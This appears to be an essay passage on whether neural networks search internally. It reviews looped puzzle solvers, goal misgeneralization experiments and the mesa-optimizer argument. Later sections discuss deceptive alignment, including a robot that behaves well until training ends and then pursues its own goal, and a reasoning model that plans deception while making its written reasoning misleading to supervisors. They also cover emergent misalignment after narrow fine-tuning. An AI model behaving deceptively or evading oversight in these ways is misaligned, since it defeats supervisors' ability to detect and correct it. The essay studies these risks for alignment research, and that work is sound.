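| Moving on from solved puzzles early in training | 82.2% | 84.8% |

The first two networks fit the training puzzles about equally well, but the first had mostly memorized them. The second has to use the same weights at every step, which presumably makes memorizing harder and a reusable procedure easier to learn. Jolicoeur-Martineau likewise suspected that recursion helps by reducing overfitting, but had no theory to support this. Neither result shows what the procedure is.

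### Gradual averages and sudden solutions

HRM seems to refine its answers on average across many puzzles. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found that its number of wrong Sudoku cells fell steadily over 16 segments. The number also fell for two simpler looped transformers, one of which slightly outperformed HRM. An ordinary transformer stayed above 30 wrong cells.

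Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that the loss on an individual puzzle typically drops quickly, stays level for many segments, and then falls to zero almost at once or not at all. The average over many puzzles can still fall smoothly. If 16 puzzles each go from 20 wrong cells to none, one puzzle per segment, the average falls by 1.25 cells per segment even though no puzzle improves gradually.

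During the level stretch, the state often stays near a false fixed point, which corresponds to a wrong answer. To see what attracts the network there, Ren and Liu counted rule violations:

$$E(\hat y)=\sum_u\sum_{d=1}^{9}\max\bigl(0,\;n_d(u)-1\bigr),$$

where $u$ runs over the rows, columns and boxes of the answer $\hat y$, and $n_d(u)$ is the number of times digit $d$ appears in $u$. A row with two 5s adds 1, and a valid grid scores 0. In the example they mapped, the false fixed point was a shallow local minimum of $E$. On a straight line from there to the solution, the number of conflicts first rose slightly and then fell to zero. This would explain why the network gets stuck, but Ren and Liu considered it premature to say that HRM minimizes $E$.

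They also found that HRM can fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell. After reaching the correct answer on very easy puzzles, it kept that answer only about 75% of the time, whereas a general Sudoku algorithm would always keep it. The training set contained only very hard puzzles, and adding easier versions of them fixed the problem.

HRM's state accumulates useful information, so Ren and Liu's conclusion that HRM guesses instead of reasoning is a little too strong. When Rodrigues and Kang froze $z_H$ near the start, cell accuracy fell by 9.1 points, and moving a later $z_H$ into an earlier segment slightly improved the result. Less information builds up on mazes, because HRM finds most of the route in its first update.

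*Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* reports similar behavior in TRM. The network reaches a candidate answer early, later rounds mostly stabilize it, and failed runs stay at a wrong answer instead of exploring further. The paper calls this adaptive search, but a single run follows one path until it settles.

### Starting again from somewhere else

A state that draws in nearby states is an *attractor*, and a network can have several for the same puzzle. For a one-number example, take the update

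$$f(z)=\frac{z(3-z^2)}{2}.$$

Starting at 0.5, the state moves to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 and approaches 1. Starting at −0.5, it approaches −1 in the same way. If only 1 stands for the right answer, extra rounds from −0.5 bring the state closer to the wrong one, though a new starting point might help.

Ren and Liu created new starts indirectly, by swapping the digits in a puzzle. Turning every 3 into a 7 and every 7 into a 3, for example, gives the network a different input but an equivalent problem. They also ran ten versions of the network saved at different points in training, and took a majority vote among the runs that had halted. Together with the easier training puzzles, these methods raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 96.9%.

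Huang, Geng and Kolter instead trained a TRM-style network from random starting states, with a little noise added in every round. This made the correct attractors easier to reach, and accuracy on their mazes rose from 44.9% to 82.2%. More rounds and more starts then both helped:

| Outer rounds | Starts | Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| 64 | 1 | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| 64 | 128 | 99.8% | 93.0% |

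With many starts, one way to choose among the answers is to take the one from the run with the smallest *residual*, $\|f(z;x)-z\|$, which measures how much another round would change the state. In the original TRM, this could do worse than a majority vote because the state also converges at wrong answers. After the new training, choosing by residual matched or beat the vote, so a small residual is a useful sign of correctness in the retrained network.

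Running 128 starts and choosing one result is a search, but, as in AlphaZero, people wrote the part that compares the candidates.

### Answers that settle before the loops end

Most puzzles need far fewer rounds than the hardest ones. On a smaller Sudoku test, Huang, Geng and Kolter's network had a limit of 1,024 rounds and a trained component that could stop it earlier. It used an average of 58.7 rounds and reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 96.1% when every puzzle ran to the limit.

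A looped network's state can keep moving after its answer has settled. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, studied slow oscillations around correct solutions in HRM and in a network called FPRM, which stops when it reaches a fixed point. Once FPRM's state was close to a solution, removing the oscillation made it settle sooner without changing the answer. Suppressing the oscillation before the answer was stable lowered accuracy. Such movement can therefore be part of the computation early in a run, even if it may accomplish nothing later.

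Training can also reduce a network's need to iterate. In *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026), an ordinary transformer proposes an answer, and a second network refines it until it reaches a fixed point, where it stops changing. With 27 million parameters, this design solved 91.4% of Sudoku-Extreme and 93.1% of Maze-Hard. As training went on, the transformer's proposals moved closer to the fixed point, and eventually the researchers could remove the refinement step at run time with little loss. They call this *equilibrium internalization*. The transformer learns to predict the result of refinement, much as AlphaZero's policy network learns to predict the result of its search.

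### Loops in language models

Looped language models often settle into a repeated cycle. Blayney and Arroyo (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many such models each layer in the loop converges to its own fixed point. The state therefore follows the same path in every round, and the attention heads stop changing their behavior from one round to the next. Within each round, the layers go through stages similar to those of an ordinary transformer. This looks more like repeated processing of one state than a search that moves on to new candidates, although a fixed point could in principle store several candidates at once.

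A model's relative scores for the possible answers can keep changing even when its top answer does not. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) studied this in Huginn and Ouro, using multiple-choice questions. Suppose answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and −1 partway through, and end with scores of 3, 2 and 1.5. All three scores rose by at least 1, which does not affect their order. C's score rose by a further 1.5, but A is still first because C started 3 points behind it.

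Luo and Yu compared two tests for recognizing that the leading answer will last. The cautious test assumes that the largest change between any two scores could count against the leading answer. The other considers which answers actually gained and how far behind they were, and it identified a lasting answer earlier, by 22% to 34% of the total number of rounds. It needs the final scores, so it cannot be used to decide when a model should stop. The comparison used only 32 questions from each of two benchmarks.

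The output layer of any language model scores every possible token, so it always produces scores for A, B and C. These scores would change from round to round even if the loop were refining a single representation of the question, so the changes don't show that the model is comparing alternatives.

### Scores for candidate answers

There is better evidence that the states contain information about whether an answer is good. In HRM, Rodrigues and Kang's linear probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, and with about 83% accuracy whether it was correct. But removing the directions the probes found changed HRM's performance no more than removing random directions did. This means the probes had not found a score that controls the answer, although HRM may still respond to rule violations by using copies of the information elsewhere in its state.

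The researchers also tried *sparse autoencoders*, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. If HRM evaluates its answers, the evaluation is probably spread across much of the state. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, when researchers cut the connections between two competing routes, both routes remained.

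*Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports a similar signal in Huginn, which was trained without feedback on which intermediate states were good. A classifier trained on the sequence of states could estimate whether the model would reach a correct answer. Selecting among several sequences with this classifier improved the results, though here too the comparison takes place outside the loop.

HRM and TRM have a score of this kind built in. With each answer, TRM outputs an estimate of whether that answer is correct, which is used during training to determine when to move on to another puzzle. Corbett, Sood and colleagues, in *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, add noise to the states of such networks to produce several nearby runs, and use this stopping signal to give more weight to the promising ones. An ordinary run has only one current answer, so the signal can indicate when to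 stop but can't be used to choose between answers.

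## Why misaligned optimization is thought to need internal search

The evidence for search inside trained networks is patchy. The Sokoban network comes closest, while looped puzzle solvers mostly refine one answer at a time. How reassuring this is depends on an argument that Hubinger and colleagues made in 2019, which links the most worrying kind of misalignment to networks that search:

1. A network that searches chooses its outputs by an objective represented inside it.
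2. Training only evaluates outputs on the training problems, so it does not settle what that objective favors elsewhere.
3. A search can still find good ways to reach its objective when the situation is new.
4. If the objective is wrong, the network will therefore pursue the wrong thing competently.
5. If the search also takes the network's own training into account, it may find that behaving well for now is the best way to reach the objective later.

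A mesa-optimizer is *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not on all the data it may receive later. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the two objectives agree. *Outer alignment* is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers want.

An amortized policy is usually expected to fail in less alarming ways. Far from its training data, its stored responses stop making sense, or it repeats a habit that no longer fits. The blog post *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) illustrates the difference with a robot trained to put strawberries in a metal bucket. Because the bucket gleamed in the sun, the robot learned to throw strawberries at the brightest thing around. If the robot is a "dumb collection of reflexes", it will throw them at a streetlight the first time its programmers test it at night,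 and they will correct it. A capable mesa-optimizer with the same aim might throw them into the bucket during the test and at the streetlight afterwards.

### How training leaves the objective open

If a mesa-optimizer always finds the best policy for its own objective, training amounts to one optimization wrapped around another:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\right].$$

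The base objective $O_{\text{base}}$ scores the policy $\pi_\theta$, not the mesa-objective $O_{\text{mesa}}$ that produced it, so policies with different mesa-objectives get the same score if they behave the same way in training.

Suppose the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, the lamp lights ten seconds later, and training rewards light. A network that maximizes light and one that maximizes button presses will behave identically. The delay before the reward shows that it comes from the light rather than the button press, but both networks get the same reward, so training does not favor one over the other.

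Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways a model with the wrong objective can still perform well in training. A cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors will clean well until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. One whose objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner may eventually vacuum up the soil in a potted plant. A robot whose objective is for as little stuff as possible to exist could be useful only because it wrongly predicts that cleaning destroys dirt, so learning more about the world would make it behave worse.

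Training may even favor such substitute objectives, because they save computation. If evolution had given people the single aim of spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Avoiding pain takes much less computation. A penalty on running time could therefore discourage learned search but, where search develops anyway, favor objectives that are easy to compute over the correct one.

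### Agents that kept their skills and lost the goal

Reinforcement learning experiments support the claim that training can leave open which goal an agent learns. The best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

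*Goal misgeneralization* is this combination of retained skill and a wrong goal. To separate it from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function, and the other is that it is following an arbitrary rule. If the reward is low but

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau),$$

so that the goal-directed explanation makes the path more likely, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to a policy that reliably went to the goal's old location. A policy that had memorized one route and moved randomly elsewhere got 6.7%.

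The test measures only behavior, so it cannot show whether an agent searches. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. One of their results fits a stored tendency better than a search. They trained the agent with a *critic*, which estimates the value of each state. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent went straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So the agent was not choosing moves to maximize the critic's estimate, the only value estimate its designers had built in, although it could have had another objective.

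*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) drops any requirement that the network represent a goal. By its definition, the network must be capable of the intended task in the new setting but behave as if it had a different goal. In one example, other researchers had trained an agent to visit colored spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order. The agent skillfully followed the new bot around obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. When Shah and colleagues instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map.

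The same agent therefore showed both kinds of failure, and the competent failure was worse. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, while following the wrong bot led to a large negative score. But following a partner is also an old habit, and an agent can use a great deal of skill in carrying out a habit, so the usual contrast between amortized policies that repeat habits and searchers that competently pursue wrong goals is too simple.

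In an even simpler case, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, with ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, its first reply was "What's 6?" A learned pattern of putting questions before the answer would explain this without any search.

More varied training fixed or reduced several of these failures. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, while agents trained on longer episodes went back to collecting apples. This remedy works if designers can recognize which situation is missing from training and the agent's behavior in that situation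 reveals the problem.

### A maze network with an editable target

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the networks trained by Langosco's group. The network controls a mouse in a maze that contains cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 region at the top right. The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory, so it computes each move from scratch in one forward pass.

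In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner diverge, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the walking distance. The companion post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* notes that only the walking distance should matter to an agent trained to maximize discounted reward. It also reports that the mouse sometimes goes to neither place, so even "cheese" and "corner" together do not fully describe its goals.

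Eleven of the 128 channels at a layer about halfway through the network track the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, though this worked less well for places far from the path to the top-right corner. Moving the real cheese was more effective than any of these edits.

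The network thus contains a target that researchers can partly replace without impairing the network's ability to navigate. Under the 2019 argument, this is some of what a searcher would have, but Mini and colleagues did not test whether the network compares routes, so their results neither show a search nor rule one out. They do make it harder to infer a search from the fact that a network represents a goal. The mixture of context-dependent goals also fits poorly with the assumption that a single objective determines everything a network does.

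### When a learned search stops being competent

The argument also assumes that a search stays competent in new situations. This is reasonable for a hand-written program with an accurate model of its environment, but less so for a search produced by gradient descent, because the search procedure is learned from the same training data as the objective. For example, the Sokoban network's routes faded on boards larger than those in training. A learned search can therefore fail through incompetence, much as a set of stored rules can.

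Stored rules could still be more fragile than internal search. One of Hubinger's co-authors expected a controller to stop working on unfamiliar inputs sooner than a selector would. The goal misgeneralization experiments are only a mild test of this, since moving a coin or replacing a partner leaves most of the game unchanged. The agent's skill disappeared after a larger change, turning the picture upside down. A policy without search may be dangerous mainly in situations that are new in one respect and familiar in most others, but a system that works in the real world will encounter many of these.

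### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *deceptively aligned* if it performs well on the base objective only to protect its own, different objective from being changed. They give three conditions for this. The network's objective must extend beyond the next weight update. The network must model the fact that training selects it for some base objective, and have some idea of what that objective is. It must also expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

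Their example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the objective of the robot's search is to reach corner B. The robot has two training episodes, then three in which the weights no longer change. If it goes to B during training, an update replaces its objective with reaching A. A robot that goes to B in the first episode reaches B only once, while one that goes to A in both training episodes and then switches to B reaches it three times.

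The result depends on how much the robot's objective counts later episodes. If each episode counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, waiting is worth

$$\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\gamma^4,$$

compared with 1 for going to B immediately. With $\gamma=0.9$ waiting is worth 2.20, and with $\gamma=0.5$ it is worth 0.44. Below about 0.68, the robot does better by going to B at once, which reveals its objective and leads training to correct it.

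A possible defense is therefore to train networks whose objectives do not extend past the current episode. But grading a network only on short-term results might not be enough. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* points out that evolution cannot reward people for anything that happens long after their deaths, yet people still build for posterity. Hubinger and colleagues thought long-term objectives would most plausibly arise when the training task requires planning across episodes.

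A network could learn about its training from ordinary inputs. For example, a system that forecasts technology stocks might receive data on current AI methods and infer its own situation from them. If it then behaved perfectly, its objective would no longer affect its outputs, so training would do little to change that objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe the objective as "crystallizing". More training would improve the network's model of what its trainers want without making that its objective.

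If a network learns the right objective before it has a model of its own training, it has no wrong objective to hide. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the network will model its training first, because many wrong objectives fit the training data and the network will probably have one of them at that point. But they present this as a hypothesis, and their three conditions require a lot of the network.

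Search matters more here than in goal misgeneralization. The robot's weights are never updated after a visit to B in the last three episodes, so training cannot have reinforced the switch to B. A network that searches can derive the switch from its objective and a prediction of when training ends. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski similarly thought that a controller without search might be severely misaligned, but "not through explicitly planned treacherous turns", meaning planned switches from good behavior to bad. He added that making such statements with confidence would require a much better understanding of mesa-optimizers.

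A stored rule could produce something similar. Human writing describes many people who behave well while someone is watching and badly afterwards. A network trained to imitate that writing could learn the pattern and respond to signs of supervision without working out why concealment is useful. Such a rule would probably cover only signs that resemble those in the data, whereas a planner could recognize a new kind of opportunity.

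The same limitation applies to seeking power. In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk about the Sokoban project, Garriga-Alonso (2023) said his main reason for studying the topic was planning toward poorly understood long-term goals. Seizing resources helps with many goals, so a planner could arrive at it while pursuing almost any of them. But an agent can also learn in training to seek resources for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. The agent had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal, but the experiment did not show that it planned. If an agent found a means that had never helped in training, that would be harder to explain without planning.

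### Broad misalignment from narrow training

Later experiments on language models revealed a kind of misalignment that fits neither side of the original contrast. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming, a behavior called *emergent misalignment*. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

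One explanation is that the model treats the training data as evidence about the kind of person who would write it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model was given identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and the other cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. A small set of directions captured much of this difference in four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code.

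Nadaf then removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. These results are good causal evidence that a representation of the speaker's character is involved, at least in this model.

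It is weaker evidence about how the effects of narrow training normally spread. Removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the intervention may have blocked more than the spread. Nadaf's own fine-tuning on code did not reproduce the original contrast. Training on insecure code led to misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases, and training on the educational version led to them in 4.5% to 8.0%.

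Other work also suggests that much of the structure exists before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction taken from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method.

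None of these experiments tested for internal search, and their results can be explained without it. A model can recommend a crime in one answer without comparing plans, and a shift in the character it imitates would affect many subjects at once. In this case an amortized policy fails without being incompetent or repeating what it practiced, since Nadaf counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent, and the questions were unrelated to the training data. The finding also weakens Millidge's expectation that an amortized system will behave in new situations much as it did before, because a small amount of new training can change which of its many learned patterns it uses.

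A model's overall rate of misaligned behavior does not show what kind of misalignment it has. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of misaligned behavior, and finds that two models with nearly the same overall rate can have very different mixes of these behaviors. A model that gives reckless advice and one that misleads its supervisors could have the same overall rate, although only misleading supervisors would make testing less reliable.

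### Which failures depend on search

Some failures need only stored responses, while others seem to need a procedure that can derive new plans:

| Failure | Dependence on search |
|---|---|
| Breaking down in unfamiliar situations | None: stored rules and learned searches can both break down |
| Competently heading for a wrong target | None, if the skills it takes resemble those used in training |
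| Misaligned answers on many subjects after narrow training | None shown, and a change of persona could explain them |
| Finding new means to a wrong end | Probably needs planning, because training has not stored the means |
| Behaving well until a new kind of opportunity arises | Probably needs planning, although a copied habit could work in familiar cases |

The planning in the last two rows can happen in written reasoning instead of inside a forward pass. A reasoning model can write out several courses of action, predict their results and choose one, even if every token comes from an amortized policy. If narrow training had given such a model a harmful persona, the model could take its aim from that persona and work out a strategy in writing. It could then plan a deception without containing a mesa-optimizer in any single pass.

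Even a proof that no forward pass contains a search would not rule out strategic misalignment in a model that reasons in text. It would make the written reasoning a more promising place to look for misalignment, since a long plan would have to pass through the text. Supervisors would still have to check that the text reflects the computation behind the model's actions, because a model planning to deceive them would have a reason to make the text misleading.

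## Whether the boundary between stored solutions and search is sharp

If planned deception depends on search, it matters which networks search. AlphaZero clearly searches and a printed book of chess openings does not, but the Sokoban network and Leela are harder to classify. This is partly because researchers disagree about what counts as search, and partly because a series of small changes can gradually turn stored solutions into search.

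### Tables, unrolled loops and good estimates

Suppose a search program $S$ takes a maze $x$ from a finite set and returns the first turn. Someone could run $S$ on every maze and record the results in a table $T$. Then $T(x)=S(x)$ for every maze, but looking up an answer requires no search. An agent that remembers what it has seen can also use a table, with one row for every possible history. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, notes that such a table could exist for any policy that performs well, but that its length grows exponentially with time. With ten possible observations per step, a table for twenty steps needs $10^{20}$ rows.

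A loop can also be unrolled into a stack of layers. If a looped network applies the same block eight times, an ordinary network with eight copies of the block computes the same output and goes through the same intermediate states, which the table does not. If the loop compares routes, the stack compares them too. So a network can search without a loop, and unrolling a search does not make it a stored answer.

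Finally, a search can shrink gradually as its estimates improve. The search program A* always explores next the square $s$ with the lowest value of

$$g(s) + w\,h(s),$$

where $g(s)$ is the number of steps from the entrance, $h(s)$ is an estimate of the steps remaining, and $w$ sets how much the estimate counts. Take an empty 10 by 10 grid with the entrance at the left end of the fifth row and the exit at the right end. Let $h$ be the walking distance to the exit if there were no walls, and let the program try the exit first when several squares tie. With $w=0$ it spreads out evenly and visits 66 squares. With $w=\tfrac12$ it visits 28, and with $w=1$ it visits only the 10 squares on the direct route. Only one number in the code has changed, but the program now walks straight to the exit, much as a stored rule would.

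### A table with $2^{100}$ rows

The table is far larger than the program. A 10 by 10 grid whose squares can each be open or blocked has $2^{100}$ layouts, or about $10^{30}$. Storing a first turn for each would take about $2.5\times10^{30}$ bits, while a network with a billion 16-bit weights holds $1.6\times10^{10}$. Breadth-first search, which explores the nearest squares first, visits at most 100 squares in any layout, and its code fits on a page. Enlarging the grid to 11 by 11 makes the table about two million times longer but adds at most 21 squares to the search.

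A network that handles most of these mazes must therefore contain something much more compact than a table. Altair proposes limiting description length to exclude tables when asking which policies must have the structure of an agent. But a compact policy doesn't necessarily search. He points out that an agent can always get out of a maze without loops by keeping to the left wall. That rule is shorter than breadth-first search, and an agent following it never considers alternatives.

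Scott Garrabrant suggested in 2019 that a lookup table that behaves like an agent might exist only because an agent-like process had searched for it. Chess endgame tables are a real example, since programs computed their contents in advance. Replacing a search with a table can therefore just move the search earlier, as amortized optimization does.

Two recent essays apply the idea of a table to language models. According to one of them, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026), a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. A task's rarity should then predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. The essay's example is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly different rules. But the claim depends heavily on what counts as similar. If two mazes are similar whenever the same route solves both, finding the stored maze that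 matches a new one requires solving the new one first.

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* (2026) suggests that a model stores and can combine a huge number of short computations. The essay uses this idea to explain why language models have become so capable without relentlessly pursuing goals. Its evidence is mostly informal, such as the impression that models respond to a failed strategy by trying another instead of learning from the details of the failure. One reader objected that a single logic gate is also a shallow circuit, and that gates can be combined into any program. This objection seems only partly right to me. The theory could still be informative if it limited how the circuits combine, although long written reasoning loosens that limit, as the essay acknowledges.

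### Searching for a definition

Researchers looking for search inside networks need to know what counts as search. NicholasKees and janus (2022) began *Searching for Search* with familiar examples such as Monte Carlo tree search, then pointed out that people often search differently. Skilled chess players remember groups of pieces as single units, an advantage that disappears when the pieces are placed randomly. Before considering a complete plan, they may also look for threats that any good plan must deal with.

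A maze might have a single gap connecting its left half to its right half. If only 32 of 1,024 possible routes go through the gap, noticing it provides five of the ten bits needed to pick out one route, before any route is evaluated. A network that worked this way would represent gaps, so a probe trained to find candidate routes might miss its search entirely.

Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, tried to define search so that it covered such cases. A search could consider actions, outcomes or points in between, either one at a time or in groups. Binary search starts with every option and discards half at each step, whereas gradient descent repeatedly modifies a single option. Hudson's definition therefore covers any process that generates sets of options, repeatedly derives new sets from them, and ends with a single action. Hudson calls this definition useless because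 it is so broad, and even dead-end filling would arguably qualify as search under it.

Hudson suggests looking for the smaller steps that make up a search, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options. These are easier to define, but they can be ambiguous too. Merging two options, for example, has the same effect as modifying one and eliminating the other. Finding one step is also weak evidence of the others. Language models score tokens, but that alone doesn't show that they carry out the rest of a search.

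### Five separate tests

A single verdict on whether a system searches hides differences that researchers can test separately:

1. Does the system represent alternative actions, routes or answers?
2. Does it score them in a way that affects its choice?
3. Can someone replace its goal, leave the rest unchanged and have it pursue the new goal competently?
4. Do its answers improve if it computes for longer?
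5. Does its competence carry over to new instances?

The table applies these tests to seven systems. "Unknown" means that no experiment described so far settles the matter.

| System | Alternatives | Scores | Replaceable goal | More computation helps | New instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, within the heater's power |
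| Network that scores each legal chess move once | Yes, supplied by a program | Yes | No, its scores estimate the chance of winning | No | New positions yes, shuffled back row poorly |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Partly, through path strength | Unknown | Yes | New levels yes, a much larger board only after a repair |
| Leela's policy network | Yes, at least two lines of play | At the output; unknown inside | Unknown | No, its depth is fixed | New positions yes, changed rules unknown |
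| Looped network at its fixed point | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | Depends on the network |
| Tree-search engine | Yes | Yes | Yes, though its heuristics may not suit the new goal | Yes | Yes, if it has the rules |

A system can have some features of search without others, so systems do not fall along a single scale. A thermostat has a replaceable goal and works in rooms it has never controlled, but it does not compare options, unless one accepts Hudson's suggestion that it searches over "up" and "down". A network that scores every legal move compares many options but cannot use extra time. Whether this counts as search depends on whether one gives more weight to comparing options or to being able to keep looking.

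More computation does not change the output of a looped network that has reached a fixed point. This does not rule out search, because more computation would not change the result of a search that has already finished either.

For most of the trained networks, it is unknown whether the goal can be replaced. This is unfortunate because the argument about misaligned search concerns systems that keep their competence while pursuing the wrong goal. In the closest experiment, researchers could partly move a cheese-seeking maze network's target by editing a single activation.

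### Replacing the goal of a search

John Wentworth based an alignment proposal on this property in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Researchers would find an AI's internal search, find the AI's concept of a suitable goal, such as doing what the user intends, and make that concept the target of the search. This would remove the problem of inner alignment, but people would still have to choose the right goal. The proposal assumes that the AI has a usable concept of the goal and a search that accepts different targets.

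NicholasKees and janus note that a system that breaks problems into subproblems has to give its search a new target for each one. Training could therefore favor a search whose target can be replaced, even if the overall task never changed.

In a discussion of Wentworth's proposal, Rohin Shah doubted that advanced systems would work this way. A model with $10^{15}$ operations available cannot compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, so most of its skill would lie in generating good plans. If training had tuned the generator to the old goal, changing the target would not be enough to redirect the model.

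Suppose someone moves the exit of the empty grid to the bottom left corner, five squares below the entrance, and runs A* with $w=1$. The program visits 6 squares if the estimate $h$ measures the distance to the new exit, 91 if it still measures the distance to the old one, and 26 if there is no estimate. The search still reaches the new exit, but here a heuristic made for the old one is worse than none. Another commenter made the same point about Stockfish. If it were given a new goal concerning the number of pawns, it could still search, but its heuristics for winning would be useless and its endgame tables would need recomputing.

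Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics for many goals by relaxing the problem. For instance, ignoring the walls of a maze gives an estimate of the distance to any exit. The program in the example gets its count of 6 this way. Shah eventually agreed that retargeting might work for a system that calls a general search on its subproblems, if researchers replaced only the goal of the outermost call. He still expected trained systems to be more specialized. Retargetability could be a matter of degree under either position, and experiments could measure it by how much skill a system keeps after its goal changes.

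### Goals without a score for every outcome

The tests for scores and replaceable goals assume that a goal is something like a scoring function. In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo (2026) questions this assumption and proposes that an agent's goal is often a model of how it wants the world to be, the counterpart of its model of how the world is. An architect may have a detailed idea of the perfect cathedral and keep moving the design toward it, without being able to say how much worse each alternative would be. Ngo describes utility functions as "global but shallow" and goal-models as "local but deep". He calls the idea inchoate because he does not know exactly what a world-model is.

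On this view, whether an agent selects or controls can depend on how far it is from its goal. A student who wants to run a large company has to choose among plans, whereas a chief executive mostly keeps the company on course. Ngo thinks that people choose plans partly to preserve an image of themselves. This would make the outermost process control, so selection would not simply set goals for control to carry out. A reader disagreed with his use of the terms, arguing that the student's choice is control in Demski's sense because the student can have only one career. The reader's example of something closer to selection was a dancer who performs several dances for a coach and keeps the one the coach prefers.

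Another reader's example shows that a system can have an adjustable goal without searching. A *decision transformer* learns to predict recorded behavior, such as the moves of people playing video games. To make it act, someone specifies an outcome, such as winning, and the model predicts the actions that would go with it. According to the reader, this works fairly well and needs little computation, but the model does not reliably choose the action most likely to produce the outcome. Its predictions depend on how the recorded players tended to continue, including their mistakes. Fully correcting this would amount to searching the tree of possible futures. An adjustable goal is therefore poor evidence of search unless the system also finds good ways to reach goals that players rarely achieved in its training data.

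### What behavior leaves open and what editing can add

Any finite search has an equivalent table, so a system's behavior alone cannot prove that it searches. Behavior can rule out a table, however, if the system's size is limited. A table with a trillion rows would cover only about one in $10^{18}$ of the layouts of the 10 by 10 grid, so a network that solves randomly chosen new mazes is not reading its answers from such a table. It might still be following a simple rule, such as keeping to the left wall, instead of searching. Solving mazes with loops would rule out wall following, but the network might be using another compact rule.

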